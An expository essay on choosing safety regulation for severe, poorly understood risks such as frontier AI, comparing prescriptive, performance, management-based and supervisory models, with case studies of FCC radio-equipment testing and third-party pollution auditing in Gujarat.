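# Choosing regulatory models for technologies with severe, novel and poorly understood risks

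## Types of regulation and who produces the evidence

Safety regulation uses binding rules to limit the harm that industries do to workers, the public and the environment. A legislature or an agency issues the rules, checks whether companies follow them and penalises those that do not. Under some models, agencies list the equipment that a company must install. Under others, they decide product by product what may go on sale, review a company's own argument that its plant is safe, or station inspectors permanently on site.

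Choosing among these models is hardest for a technology that could do severe harm, has little operating history and fails in ways that nobody yet understands well. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is now such a technology. A government has to decide what to require of companies and, separately, how to check whether they have done it. An agency can issue an excellent rule and still rely entirely on companies' own claims that they comply.

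### Four kinds of rule

The usual labels for safety rules are misleading because officials in different industries use the same label for different things. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, tried to clear this up in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). Its second chapter, *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, classifies the rules using two distinctions.

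A rule can require a means (an action the company must take) or an end (a result it must reach). It can also target one contributor to a danger, which the committee calls "micro", or the whole danger, which it calls "macro". American car regulation has both kinds of target. Hundreds of safety standards cover lights, brakes, stability and so on, and each addresses one factor that makes crashes more likely or more severe. For fuel economy, the government sets an average for a maker's whole fleet and leaves weight, engine size and shape to the maker.

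Combining the two distinctions gives four combinations. The examples below come from an invented rulebook for cold stores that use ammonia, a toxic gas, as a refrigerant.

| | The rule commands a means | The rule commands an end |
|---|---|---|
| It targets one contributor | Prescriptive rule: "Fit a steel shut-off valve to every ammonia tank." | Performance standard: "Any leak from a tank must stop within ten seconds." |
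| It targets the whole problem | Management-based rule: "Identify every way ammonia could escape, write a plan to control each one, and review the plan every year." | General duty or liability: "Let no escape of ammonia hurt anyone, and pay for the damage if one does." |

A prescriptive rule, such as one requiring a particular valve, is easy to follow and easy to check, since an inspector need only look for the valve. But the company must keep using that valve even after someone has invented a better one. A performance standard lets the company choose the valve, but someone then has to measure how long a leak lasts to check that the company complies.

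A management-based rule requires the company to find its own risks and to plan, document and check how it controls them, but lets it choose its equipment. Safety cases also belong in this category. A safety case is a structured argument, written by the company and backed by evidence, that a specific system is safe enough for a specific use.

The general duty seems unusual as regulation because it requires no particular step in advance. It relies on companies' fear of having to pay for harm. That fear can be weak because managers may think an accident will never happen, and a company that is insured or goes bankrupt does not pay the full cost. The National Academies note that liability can be unacceptable as the only control on catastrophic harm.

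"Performance-based" is the common name for rules in the top right cell, but some regulators also use it for management-based rules, which don't set a level of performance.

The cells also shade into one another. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003), which summarises a workshop of American regulators and academics, gives the example of plants growing beside railway track. A loose standard requires the railway to keep them from becoming a fire hazard, while a tight one requires it to keep them at least three feet from the track. Both set an end, but the tight standard leaves the railway much less to decide, and the loose one leaves the inspector to judge what counts as a fire hazard. A standard can be so strict that it works as a prescriptive rule. The National Academies cite an American limit on engine exhaust, which the Environmental Protection Agency cut by nearly 90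 per cent in 2007. Most engine makers could comply only by using a catalytic converter.

The grid classifies only commands. It leaves out the ways of securing compliance, which an agency can attach to rules of different kinds. These include inspections, audits and approval before use, where nobody may sell or operate a product until a regulator has accepted the evidence for it. They also include continuous supervision, in which officials may demand non-public information at any time and step in at their discretion.

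### What the choice depends on

According to the committee, the outcome of regulation depends on the rule's design and on factors related to the problem, the industry and the regulator.

The right type of regulation depends partly on how severe the harm would be, how often it occurs, how well people understand its causes and whether a trusted remedy exists. A prescriptive rule works for corrosion of buried steel pipe because engineers know the mechanism and have a standard treatment for it. Disasters that arise from many faults acting together are much harder to prevent with such rules. An agency can require sound valves, working alarms and trained staff, one rule at a time, and still miss the combination of faults that causes an explosion.

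A single rule suits a few companies with similar plants far better than hundreds of firms with different equipment. Large companies tend to like management-based rules because they have the engineers to write their own plans, while small ones often prefer to be told exactly what to do. Where the technology changes quickly, a prescriptive rule may be out of date before the agency can amend it. Companies' own incentives also matter, since an airline loses customers if its planes crash, whereas a firm whose products do harm slowly has less reason to look for that harm.

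The choice of model also depends on the agency's legal powers, budget, staff and time. An inspector with a checklist can visit several sites in a day. Judging the quality of a company's risk analysis takes different skills, and American pipeline regulators have struggled to hire people who have them, partly because industry pays more. A weak agency is a reason to hesitate over an ambitious rule, but also a reason to strengthen the agency, since legislators can change its powers and budget.

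The committee was asked to compare the advantages and disadvantages of "prescriptive" and "performance-based" rules and to advise when an agency should choose the latter. It set out the usual claims for each type but warned against choosing on that basis, because a rule's merits depend on its details and setting. A committee member and the study's staff director were blunter in an essay for a wider public, The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, complaining that regulators had drifted toward "simplistic lists of generic advantages and disadvantages". The warning is sensible, but it doesn't much help an agency that needs a starting point.

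### Similar firms, measurable results, or neither

A more definite answer had come fifteen years earlier. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divided a company's activity into planning, acting and output, and matched a kind of rule to each stage. A management-based rule intervenes in the planning, a prescriptive rule in the acting and a performance standard at the output. (Cary Coglianese later sat on the National Academies committee, whose grid adapts his work, so the agreement between the two frameworks is not independent confirmation.)

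Their argument turns on cost. If a government could research, write, monitor and enforce rules for nothing, any kind would serve. Officials could compile an endlessly detailed list of equipment and amend it whenever the technology changed. In practice each kind of rule is affordable only under certain conditions:

- A prescriptive rule suits companies that run similar operations with stable technology, because one good solution fits nearly all of them.
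- A performance standard suits problems where the agency can cheaply measure the result, or something closely tied to it.
- A management-based rule suits companies that differ widely and whose results are hard to measure. The agency can neither name the right equipment nor check the outcome, so it makes the company do the analysis.

Either of the older types of regulation will do if companies are alike and their results are measurable. The argument for management-based rules is that a company knows its own machinery and staff better than a visiting official does.

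Food safety was one of their test cases. American meat inspectors had long relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but perishable food sometimes has to leave the plant before the results come back. Plants also vary greatly. In the late 1990s the government therefore began to require a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each company lists the hazards at every stage of processing, picks the points where it can control them, sets a limit for each point and keeps records.

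Afterwards, salmonella in meat samples fell by about 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product, and the combined incidence of seven bacterial illnesses that the government tracks fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. These before-and-after figures support the theory only modestly because, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge, they do not account for other causes.

In 2000 and 2001 the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth, slightly under 1 per cent of the plants it inspected. It found significant violations in 44 of them, and in 42 of those the company's hazard analysis was incomplete. The department already had inspectors in these plants continuously, but they could check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate.

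Coglianese and Lazer concede that management-based rules may be hardest to enforce where they are most needed. An agency that knows too little to specify equipment or measure results may also know too little to recognise good management. A company with the expertise to find hazards an inspector would miss can also leave those hazards out of its plan without the inspector noticing. The National Academies add that the benefits can fade once managers have fixed the easier problems, because planning can then turn into paperwork with little relation to what happens on the site.

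### Risk and uncertainty

Management-based rules are also harder to justify for new technologies, because the case for them depends on the company understanding the danger better than the agency does. That is a safe assumption for a cold store, but the maker of a new technology may know its product well and still have no idea how likely a disaster is.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. If an ammonia valve has been in use for decades, its maker can count the failures and state the chance that one will fail next year, so the danger is a risk even if the consequences would be terrible. If a plant of an entirely new design might fail in a way that no plant has failed before, nobody has a count to work from, and any probability is a guess. Severity is separate from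 this distinction, since mild dangers can also be poorly understood, and the hard cases for regulation are dangers that are both severe and uncertain.

Uncertainty weakens every kind of rule. An official who does not know how a technology fails cannot say what equipment would prevent the failure. Performance standards are no better, because they depend, as Coglianese and Nash put it, on an agency's ability to specify, measure and monitor performance. For rare disasters there is hardly anything to measure, because a badly run plant and a well run one may both go twenty years without an explosion. An agency can instead ask for predictions from a computer simulation, as nuclear regulators do, but then the standard is only as good as the model. It can also measure something that seems related to the disaster, but the National Academies warn of the "streetlight effect", the tendency to look where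 it is easiest to look. Reports of near misses may reveal better measures if the technology has been in use long enough to have had any.

Tests and operating experience can turn some uncertainty into measurable risk, and a regulator can then write firmer rules. Who does the testing affects how quickly this happens and whether anyone outside the company developing the technology can trust the results.

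### Devising, collecting and judging

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides any audit into three steps: devising the test, collecting the results and judging them. The paper advises governments on AI, but its scheme also draws on other industries and applies to safety evidence generally.

For the ammonia tanks, the agency's engineers might write the leak test, a private laboratory run it, and the agency decide whether the tank passes. Alternatively, the company might write and run the test, then send in a report, which the agency reads and accepts. In the second case the agency knows only what the company thought to look for and chose to write down, though an official can announce in either case that the agency has reviewed the tank.

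Each step can go wrong separately. A badly designed test rewards the wrong thing. The National Academies give the example of a standard for child-resistant packaging, which can produce packets that children cannot open but adults can hardly open either. Companies may also design products to pass the test while neglecting the danger it was meant to address. The obvious hazard in collecting results is that the party being assessed supplies the data. The National Academies report that such parties have manipulated or invented data in several areas of policy.

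Official inspections only partly reduce a regulator's reliance on the company's own evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors once a year and looked at a single product line. According to Coglianese and Lazer, the line was not running in about half of these visits, so the inspector had to rely on the company's paperwork alone. Meat inspectors, by contrast, were on site every day to collect evidence but could not judge the hazard analysis behind it.

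Evidence is regulator-led when a public body decides what to test and either carries out or directs the testing. Under delegation, an agency hands part of its checking to the company or to private bodies, usually third-party auditors, which are separate firms that check the company's claims. These auditors can specialise, and they reduce the workload of the agency's staff. But because they want to keep their clients, Coglianese and Lazer expect them to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors. The agency also has to work out whether the company broke the rule and, if so, whether the auditor should have noticed.

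Industries differ in who devises audits, who collects the evidence and who judges it. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, nearly all of them American, ranging from aircraft certification to company accounts. In aviation, they found public bodies heavily involved in all three steps. For cybersecurity at nuclear plants, public bodies and private parties devise the audits together, public bodies and the plant's own staff collect the evidence, and public bodies judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and a public body judges the auditors.

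Across nine cases, public bodies did more of the oversight work where the possible harm to outsiders was large, the risks were uncertain, a company's claims were expensive to verify and the information was sensitive. They also did more where a few companies dominated the market. Some of the measures behind this pattern are crude. For example, the researchers gauged uncertainty by the length of the relevant international technical standards and the share still in draft. They assumed that oversight works better when the auditor suits the conditions of the industry, and examined how existing regimes match auditors to those conditions. They did not measure whether any regime made people safer.

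The number and variety of products also limit how much testing an agency can do itself. There are too many kinds of radio device for any agency to test every one. But if a few companies make only a few products, an agency with enough skilled staff and proper access could test them all.

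## The argument for continuous, regulator-led oversight

An agency that faces severe and poorly understood dangers may need to produce its own safety evidence, and to keep producing it for as long as the technology is in use. The argument for this rules out the alternatives one by one:

- Prescriptive rules work only if officials know what causes the harm.
- Performance standards work only if results come often enough to measure.
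- Management-based rules and safety cases can do without both, but they rest on evidence that the company selects.
- Periodic inspections can test that evidence, but they miss dangers that grow between visits.

That leaves an agency that runs its own tests and follows each company without a break.

The conclusion makes one claim about who produces the evidence and another about how often. Each needs its own support, because oversight can have one feature without the other. An agency can test a product once, before it goes on sale, and then leave the company alone. It can also station inspectors in a plant for years but have them check only whether the company follows its own plan, as American meat inspectors did.

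### Known causes and measurable results

Novelty alone is a poor reason for putting an industry under continuous oversight, because a new technology can have well-understood dangers. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, distinguishes new technologies from new kinds of harm, drawing on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. An unfamiliar factory process may still burn a familiar fuel, so engineers can predict its pollution before the first factory opens. Most of the major successes in the article involved familiar risks like this, which known types of rule could control. The long disputes came when scientists discovered a new way for something to do harm. Industry was already using chlorofluorocarbons on a large scale when chemists showed in the 1970s that they help destroy the ozone layer.

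Performance standards are hard to verify when failures are rare. Suppose an agency wants 95 per cent confidence that a machine fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If each use has an independent chance p of failure, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The agency's upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The agency therefore needs about 30,000 uses without a failure to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000. If one failure occurs, it needs about 47,000 uses.

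A laboratory can easily open and close a valve 30,000 times. But to show that a type of chemical plant explodes less than once in 10,000 years of operation, a regulator needs 30,000 plant-years without an explosion, which would take a hundred plants 300 years.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* counts nuclear power and civil aviation as regulatory successes, but cautions that a few decades of low death tolls may be too short a record to tell. Praise for existing regulation should therefore be tempered. Operators do learn from smaller failures, and their knowledge of a stable system improves with time, but a major redesign undoes some of that progress because it changes how faults interact.

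### Evidence from the company

The calculation works only if it includes every trial. Suppose a company reports 30,000 clean trials but has left out five failures. With those included, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 2,850, more than three times the rate the agency thinks it has ruled out. This can happen without anyone lying, because engineers may sincerely believe that the five trials were set up wrongly and don't count.

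Some omissions are deliberate. Stein and colleagues cite oil companies' research on climate change and the auditors who withheld information in the scandal at Enron, an American energy company. People with inside access learn the most about a danger but may have little incentive to share what they learn. They also usually know the product best, so an agency that ignored company evidence would lose much of the available knowledge. The risk that insiders will withhold information is a reason to check company evidence independently and to give the agency a right to see results the company did not send.

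Fixed reporting requirements also let a company that knows exactly what the agency will ask prepare for those questions and neglect the rest. Michael Bennett, in an essay on how governments might supervise AI companies, argues that the strongest protection against this is the power to ask for anything, but he says he does not know which features of an industry make this behavior more likely.

### Faults that grow between inspections

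Suppose a fault appears on a random day and causes a disaster two weeks later. An agency that inspects once a year will catch it in time only if the inspection falls within those 14 days. The probability of that is 14/365, or about 4 per cent. Monthly inspections would raise it to about 46 per cent, and inspections every two weeks would catch every such fault.

These figures assume that inspectors always recognise the fault. If they spot it only half the time, they catch about 23 per cent of faults with monthly visits and 75 per cent with weekly visits, which give them two chances. If they can't recognise it, more visits will not help.

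The result also depends heavily on how quickly a fault does harm. If the same fault took two years to do harm, as corrosion in a pipe might, a competent yearly inspection would be enough. Bennett accepts this, and says that the right frequency depends on how fast safety can deteriorate. In many industries, an agency can examine each new product closely and then check the production line only occasionally. Continuous oversight suits industries where problems can start at any time and get worse quickly.

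The regulator also needs to be able to act quickly once it finds the fault. An inspector who visits weekly will find it, on average, three or four days after it appears, which leaves ten or eleven days before the disaster. An agency that first has to amend a rule or win a court case will act too late. Fast-moving dangers are therefore a reason to let officials act on their own judgement, as well as to visit often.

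### What an independent test is worth

None of this shows that the agency's own testing would be worth its cost. Suppose that 10 per cent of an industry's new products are unsafe and that the companies' own tests pass half of those. Without further checks, 5 per cent of all new products would be unsafe and still go on sale. An independent test that catches 90 per cent of these would stop 4.5 per cent of all new products from doing harm. The test would save an average of $450 million per product developed if each unsafe product would do $10 billion of harm, but only $45,000 if each would do $1 million.

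At the lower figure, a thorough government test could easily cost more than it saves. At the higher one, almost any test is cheap. But the 90 per cent assumes an agency that knows what to look for. If it understands the technology so poorly that its test catches only 20 per cent of what the companies missed, the savings shrink:

| Harm from one unsafe product | Saving per product if the test catches 90% | Saving per product if the test catches 20% |
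|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $450 million | $100 million |
| $1 million | $45,000 | $10,000 |

Poor understanding of a technology is the main reason not to rely on companies' evidence, but it also weakens the regulator's tests. When the potential harm is severe, even a bad test can be worth its cost, because a saving of $100 million still pays for a lot of testing. The bad test gives much less reassurance, though, because it leaves 4 per cent of all products unsafe and on sale with a government pass, compared with 0.5 per cent after the good test. If the pass makes companies or customers less careful, the bad test could do more harm than good.

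The gap between the two columns is also a reason for an agency to do research. Raising the catch rate from 20 to 90 per cent would be worth $350 million per product at the higher level of harm. Only faults that the company missed count towards this rate. An agency that repeats the company's test will tend to miss the same faults, however honestly it records the results, so its independence is most useful when it devises the test itself.

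All of these inputs are invented, and for a truly new technology nobody would know the real values. An agency could use the calculation to see what the value of a test depends on, but not to decide how much to spend.

### What continuous supervision involves

Peter Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* traces supervision to bank oversight and defines it by two powers. The first is a right to obtain non-public information without opening a formal investigation. Supervisors can read internal documents and risk assessments, sit in on meetings, interview employees at every level and ask for more data. The second is discretion over how to respond. Supervisors might give informal advice, require a change in how the company works, delay a product or begin formal enforcement.

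The power to demand information and the power to intervene depend on each other. Officials who may ask for anything have to choose what to ask for, so, as Bennett points out, wide rights to information already involve discretion. Without some power to intervene, supervisors could see a disaster coming and be unable to stop it.

Bennett adds two features that distinguish the most intensive form of supervision. The first is how often information reaches the agency. A company may send some figures daily and others quarterly, while officials meet its managers regularly, make unscheduled enquiries and occasionally examine a single topic in depth. Software can also monitor data as it arrives, but only if the data is in a standard form, so it tends to miss the unexpected. Monitoring a live data feed is therefore not necessarily closer supervision than asking a manager how she became comfortable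 with a decision.

The other feature is dedication, meaning that some staff work on only one company. They learn its technology, habits and key people, and both sides have reason to cooperate because they will deal with each other again. These staff need not be based at the company. Nuclear inspectors are, because much of what they check is physical, but many bank supervisors work elsewhere.

Continuous supervision doesn't automatically mean that the regulator gathers its own evidence. According to Bennett, supervisors generally begin by asking whether the company manages its risks well, and examine the underlying data only on important questions or when something seems wrong. They also depend on the company to collect and organise most of what they read, since even a large team cannot go through everything. To produce its own evidence, the agency needs scientists and equipment as well as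 the right to attend meetings.

### When it is feasible

Such close oversight is expensive, so Bennett considers it feasible only when accidents are extremely costly and there are few companies to supervise. In 2014, for example, the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people on each of the eight largest bank holding companies, or 120 to 160 people in all. At the same rate, an industry of a thousand firms would need at least 15,000 supervisors. An agency can keep the number manageable by setting a threshold and supervising smaller firms less closely, and it can charge the companies for the cost. The threshold then has to keep covering the firms that pose the danger, which may be hard if small firms can soon do what only large ones can do today.

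Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets a stricter standard. Governments should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim outweighs the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve the aim. The last condition is easy to overlook, because severe harm and a small number of companies can make supervision seem worth the expense even when supervisors lack a test that works.

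Discretion also has drawbacks. Wills lists arbitrary decisions, companies that cannot tell how to comply, officials who block useful innovations, and an agency whose files become a target for hackers. He also worries about capture, especially where companies can pay far more than the government. Bennett thinks most complaints about supervision, such as that staff can easily hide things from officials, apply even more strongly to other kinds of regulation. The exception is capture, which he thinks supervision tends to worsen. Supervisors spend years with the same people, may hope for a job with them, and make many decisions in confidence, so outsiders cannot see whether they were lenient.

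Remedies exist, but they tend to weaken the dedicated attention that made supervision attractive. An agency can move supervisors to another company every five years, make them wait several years before taking a job in the industry, or examine one issue across several companies at once. Moving supervisors discards what they spent years learning about a company.

### What existing regimes do

The pattern that Stein and colleagues found across their nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European, is roughly what the argument would predict. They use the word "criticality" for four conditions that seem to call for public involvement, and they chose a stand-in measure for each:

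- **Potential harm to outsiders:** the likelihood and impact of a relevant event in the British government's National Risk Register.
- **Uncertainty about the risks:** the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft.
- **Cost of verification:** how invasive the test procedure is, from checking a company's reasoning on paper, through simulations and site inspections, to experiments in real use.
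- **Sensitivity of the information:** the strictest secrecy requirement that government rules attach to information about the product.

They scored each condition as high, medium or low. The table below lists the regimes from most to least public involvement. The last column shows public attention, which they measured by the number of news search results about the industry's risks and did not count as part of criticality.

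| Regime | Potential harm | Uncertainty | Cost of verification | Sensitivity | News coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | High | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Aircraft certification | Medium | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Medical software | High | Medium | High | Low | High |
| Large online platforms (EU) | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low |
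| Cybersecurity of power grids | High | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Radio devices | Low | Low | Medium | High | Low |
| Company accounts | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Ratings of financial securities | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

The three regimes at the top score highest on criticality overall. Power grids fit this pattern less well, because a failure of the national grid would be catastrophic, yet public bodies mostly help to write the standards and leave the checking to others.

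None of the nine regimes scores high on uncertainty, so the comparison includes no technology whose risks are both severe and poorly understood. Applying the comparison's pattern to such a technology means extrapolating.

Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. The score for verification cost is based on the tests each regime already uses, so an agency that chooses invasive tests will make its industry look expensive to verify. For medical software, the researchers used an accident involving dangerous goods as the relevant event and scored the potential harm as high, although the risk register lists the impact of such an accident as limited.

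A bigger limit is that the study describes what regimes do but doesn't assess whether they work. Bennett gives a similar warning about his own method, which is to look at industries under continuous supervision and ask what would justify it. Nuclear power and finance may be supervised this way for political reasons, such as public fear of nuclear accidents. The news coverage column partly supports this, because all three regimes with high coverage are among the four with the most public involvement. Nine cases are too few to separate the effect of danger from the effect of attention.

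Researchers roughly estimate that 1,800 American officials work on auditing aircraft and 1,200 on auditing medical devices, compared with fewer than 30 for radio devices. An agency that wants to do its own checking needs a large technical staff, and will probably need to start recruiting before it knows exactly what those staff will test.

### Regulating before the risks are clear

An agency that waits until it understands a technology may no longer be able to control it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* takes this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge, a British historian of science. A new technology is relatively easy to control because few people depend on it, but nobody knows enough about its effects to choose the right controls. By the time the effects become clear, companies, workers and customers have an interest in keeping things as they are.

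Some regulation has succeeded in the last half-century, so the dilemma cannot be literally true. Governments have sometimes managed with little knowledge because they had unusually strong control. In the early 1970s, when biologists began to combine DNA from different organisms, some experts feared that modified organisms could spread catastrophically. Public bodies funded much of the research and the scientists formed a small community, so it was possible to halt the work, assess the danger and resume with stricter laboratory rules. The catastrophe did not happen, though that may have been luck. Control is much harder when a technology has many uses and its risks depend on what millions of people choose to do with it.

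Advocates of continuous supervision can cite the dilemma as a reason to give regulators powers early. Wills suggests that a government can first build expertise and an early-warning system, hold off on rigid rules, and tighten oversight if serious risks appear. This helps with the lack of knowledge, but it helps with the loss of control only if officials already have the power to intervene and are willing to use it against companies that have since become large and popular.

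Adaptive regulation is a more general answer, in which the government plans from the start to revise a rule. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report from the International Risk Governance Council, describes two components. One is a scheduled review, after which officials keep or change the rule. The other is research on the gaps in knowledge that made the original rule uncertain. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends this approach as the default for emerging technologies because information about them is scarce at first and they keep changing.

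The best-known example of required review is the US Clean Air Act, which obliges the Environmental Protection Agency to revisit its limits for major pollutants periodically. Agency staff review the published research, and an independent scientific committee checks their work. Legislators can also add a sunset clause, under which a rule expires unless they renew it. Without these measures, rules can outlast the reasons for them. For example, regulators required extra metal in cast parts as a safety margin when engineers did not fully understand them, and kept the requirement after the uncertainty had gone.

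Adaptive regulation has opponents among both companies and regulators. Companies like rules they can plan around, and suspect that revisions will only make rules stricter. Regulators are reluctant to reopen standards that took years to win, and fear that frequent changes will look arbitrary. Scheduling reviews in advance helps, since companies at least know when a rule may change.

A fixed timetable can also be too slow. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* criticises the European Union's AI Act for this. The Act schedules reviews of its provisions on prohibited and high-risk AI every year and of its governance arrangements every four years. If the technology changes in the meantime, the European Commission may propose a revision but does not have to. Supervisors can respond sooner because they can change what they request and examine without a new law. However, this makes it harder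 for companies to predict what the agency will expect of them.

Revision works best when early mistakes are small enough to learn from. For extreme outcomes, the 2026 paper separately advises governments to specify those outcomes first and then use scenarios to think through dangers that have not yet appeared. It also warns that companies may find ways round a rule, and recommends that regulators prepare to cope with harm as well as try to prevent it.

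At the IRGC conference, Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said that existing adaptive systems are often weakest at pushing for research, even in American air quality regulation. Without new evidence, a review can only reconsider what officials already knew. Companies have little reason to produce evidence that might embarrass them, so the agency has to commission that research or do it itself.

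## Radio equipment and factory emissions: private testing of well-understood risks

An agency has less need to produce its own evidence when engineers understand the hazard, a standard test exists and thousands of products need checking. Radio equipment in the United States meets all three conditions. A badly made transmitter can interfere with other people's signals, but engineers know why this happens and can measure a device's emissions in a laboratory before anyone buys it. Private bodies therefore do almost all the testing and approving.

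Who controls private testers greatly affects whether their results can be trusted. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors.

### One device, from test to sale

Suppose a company wants to sell a wireless doorbell in the United States. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) publishes technical rules for such devices, including limits on their radio emissions. These limits are performance standards, and the company knows before the test which results will pass.

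The company takes the doorbell to a private laboratory that the FCC recognises. The laboratory measures the emissions and writes a report. The company then applies to a telecommunications certification body, also private, which reviews the report and decides whether to approve the device. There are 39 such bodies, 23 of them in the United States, according to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), an order that describes this process and tightens parts of it. The bodies must send the FCC the test data behind each approval.

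The FCC can list types of equipment or testing for which a certification body must ask for its guidance before approving a product. This lets the agency's engineers focus on products that the usual test may not fit.

After the doorbell goes on sale, the certification body has to test samples of the product types it has approved, and it may ask the manufacturer to supply the samples. This check is weak because the manufacturer could pick out a good sample, and because the certification body is looking for mistakes in its own decisions.

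Suppliers of some equipment, mostly devices that emit radio energy only as a by-product, can use a simpler procedure called the Supplier's Declaration of Conformity. They declare that the product meets the rules and do not have to use an FCC-recognised laboratory. In July 2026 the FCC proposed tighter rules for these declarations, according to LexBlog's *FCC tightens rules for covered entities components* (2026).

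The FCC also delegates much of the checking of the laboratories to accreditation bodies, which assess whether each laboratory is competent. Laboratories must repeat this assessment at least every two years.

The agency delegates so much work because there are so many products. Companies filed 46,402 applications for certification in 2025, according to a count by agency staff reported in *Federal Communications Commission (FCC) Proposal Would End Chinese Labs' Role*, in the newsletter tuzarapost (2026). Even 30 officials, more than Stein and colleagues estimate for radio devices, would each have to handle more than 1,500 applications a year, or about six every working day. The system outside the agency is much larger, with a total of 706 recognised laboratories, certification bodies and accreditation bodies, according to Communications Daily's *Costs of Bad Labs Rules Should Be Minimal, FCC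 Says* (2025).

Delegation makes the work manageable, but the number of approvals is not evidence that the approved devices stay within the limits. To find out whether they do, someone independent would have to buy a random sample of devices in shops and test them.

### Copied reports and Chinese laboratories

In June 2026 the FCC moved to withdraw recognition from SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, China, that had admitted submitting falsified reports. In many of them, the laboratory had copied data from other reports. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Moves to Strip Chinese Lab of Telecom Equipment Vetting Power* (2026) adds that FCC staff found 33 device registrations that apparently relied on identical test reports, even for entirely different products.

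Certification bodies had presumably reviewed those reports and approved the devices. A reviewer who sees one report at a time is unlikely to notice that another product has the same numbers. The FCC can compare reports because it receives files from every certification body. This takes little effort and can catch careless fraud, but it would miss a laboratory that made up new numbers for each device.

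Most of the FCC's recent rules on laboratories respond to a different fear, that the Chinese government could exploit the laboratories. In 2025, laboratories in China tested 82 per cent of electronics for the American market, and laboratories in the United States tested about 4 per cent. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said that laboratories see confidential product information months before the products go on sale, and could steal designs or let insecure equipment through, according to The Korea Times' *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026).

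Until 2015 the FCC allowed testing only in the United States and in countries that had agreed to recognise American laboratories in return. Its rules were then looser until 2025, when it barred any laboratory or certification body owned, controlled or directed by an organisation it considers a threat to national security. In October 2026 it went back to a geographic rule. From 1 December 2028 it will recognise only laboratories in the United States and in countries with reciprocal agreements, which excludes mainland China. Steptoe's *FCC Adopts Geographic Limits on Equipment Testing, Bans Chinese Labs* (2026) notes that devices approved before that date will not need retesting.

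The FCC can enforce its ownership limit without finding that an owner influenced any test. *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake* (D'Attaray, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shenzhen that lost its recognition because a Chinese state-owned company held 15 per cent of it, above the 10 per cent limit. A subsidiary of the Swiss testing company SGS owned the rest and, according to the laboratory, appointed seven of its ten directors.

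Such a blunt rule makes some sense because the danger is so hard to test for. Another laboratory can repeat an emissions test, but no test will show whether a laboratory has passed a design to a government. The FCC's system was designed for dangers that can be measured, and the agency has responded to this one by regulating the testers, since it can at least check who owns a laboratory and where it is.

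This could be expensive because manufacturers will have to replace laboratories in countries without a reciprocal agreement. Those laboratories now test roughly five out of six devices, according to Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026). Trade groups had objected that a ban would needlessly reduce testing capacity, as Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Testing Labs Oppose FCC Decertification* (2025) reported.

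The new rules also change little in the commercial relationship between manufacturers and laboratories. Manufacturers still choose their laboratory, and a laboratory in Texas or Taiwan wants repeat business as much as one in Dongguan does. The FCC is now asking for comments on stronger checks after sale and on conflicts of interest where one owner controls both a laboratory and a certification body.

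### Who chooses and pays the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial of what happens when companies lose control of their auditors. Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions and sent a report to the state regulator.

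Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the scheme had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, would cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

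The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and lasted two years. For 240 plants nothing changed. For the other 233, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
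- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked some plants audited under the old system and found that the ordinary audits were unreliable. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 per cent fell in the narrow range between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself.

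Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut these false readings by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the improvement cannot have come only from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

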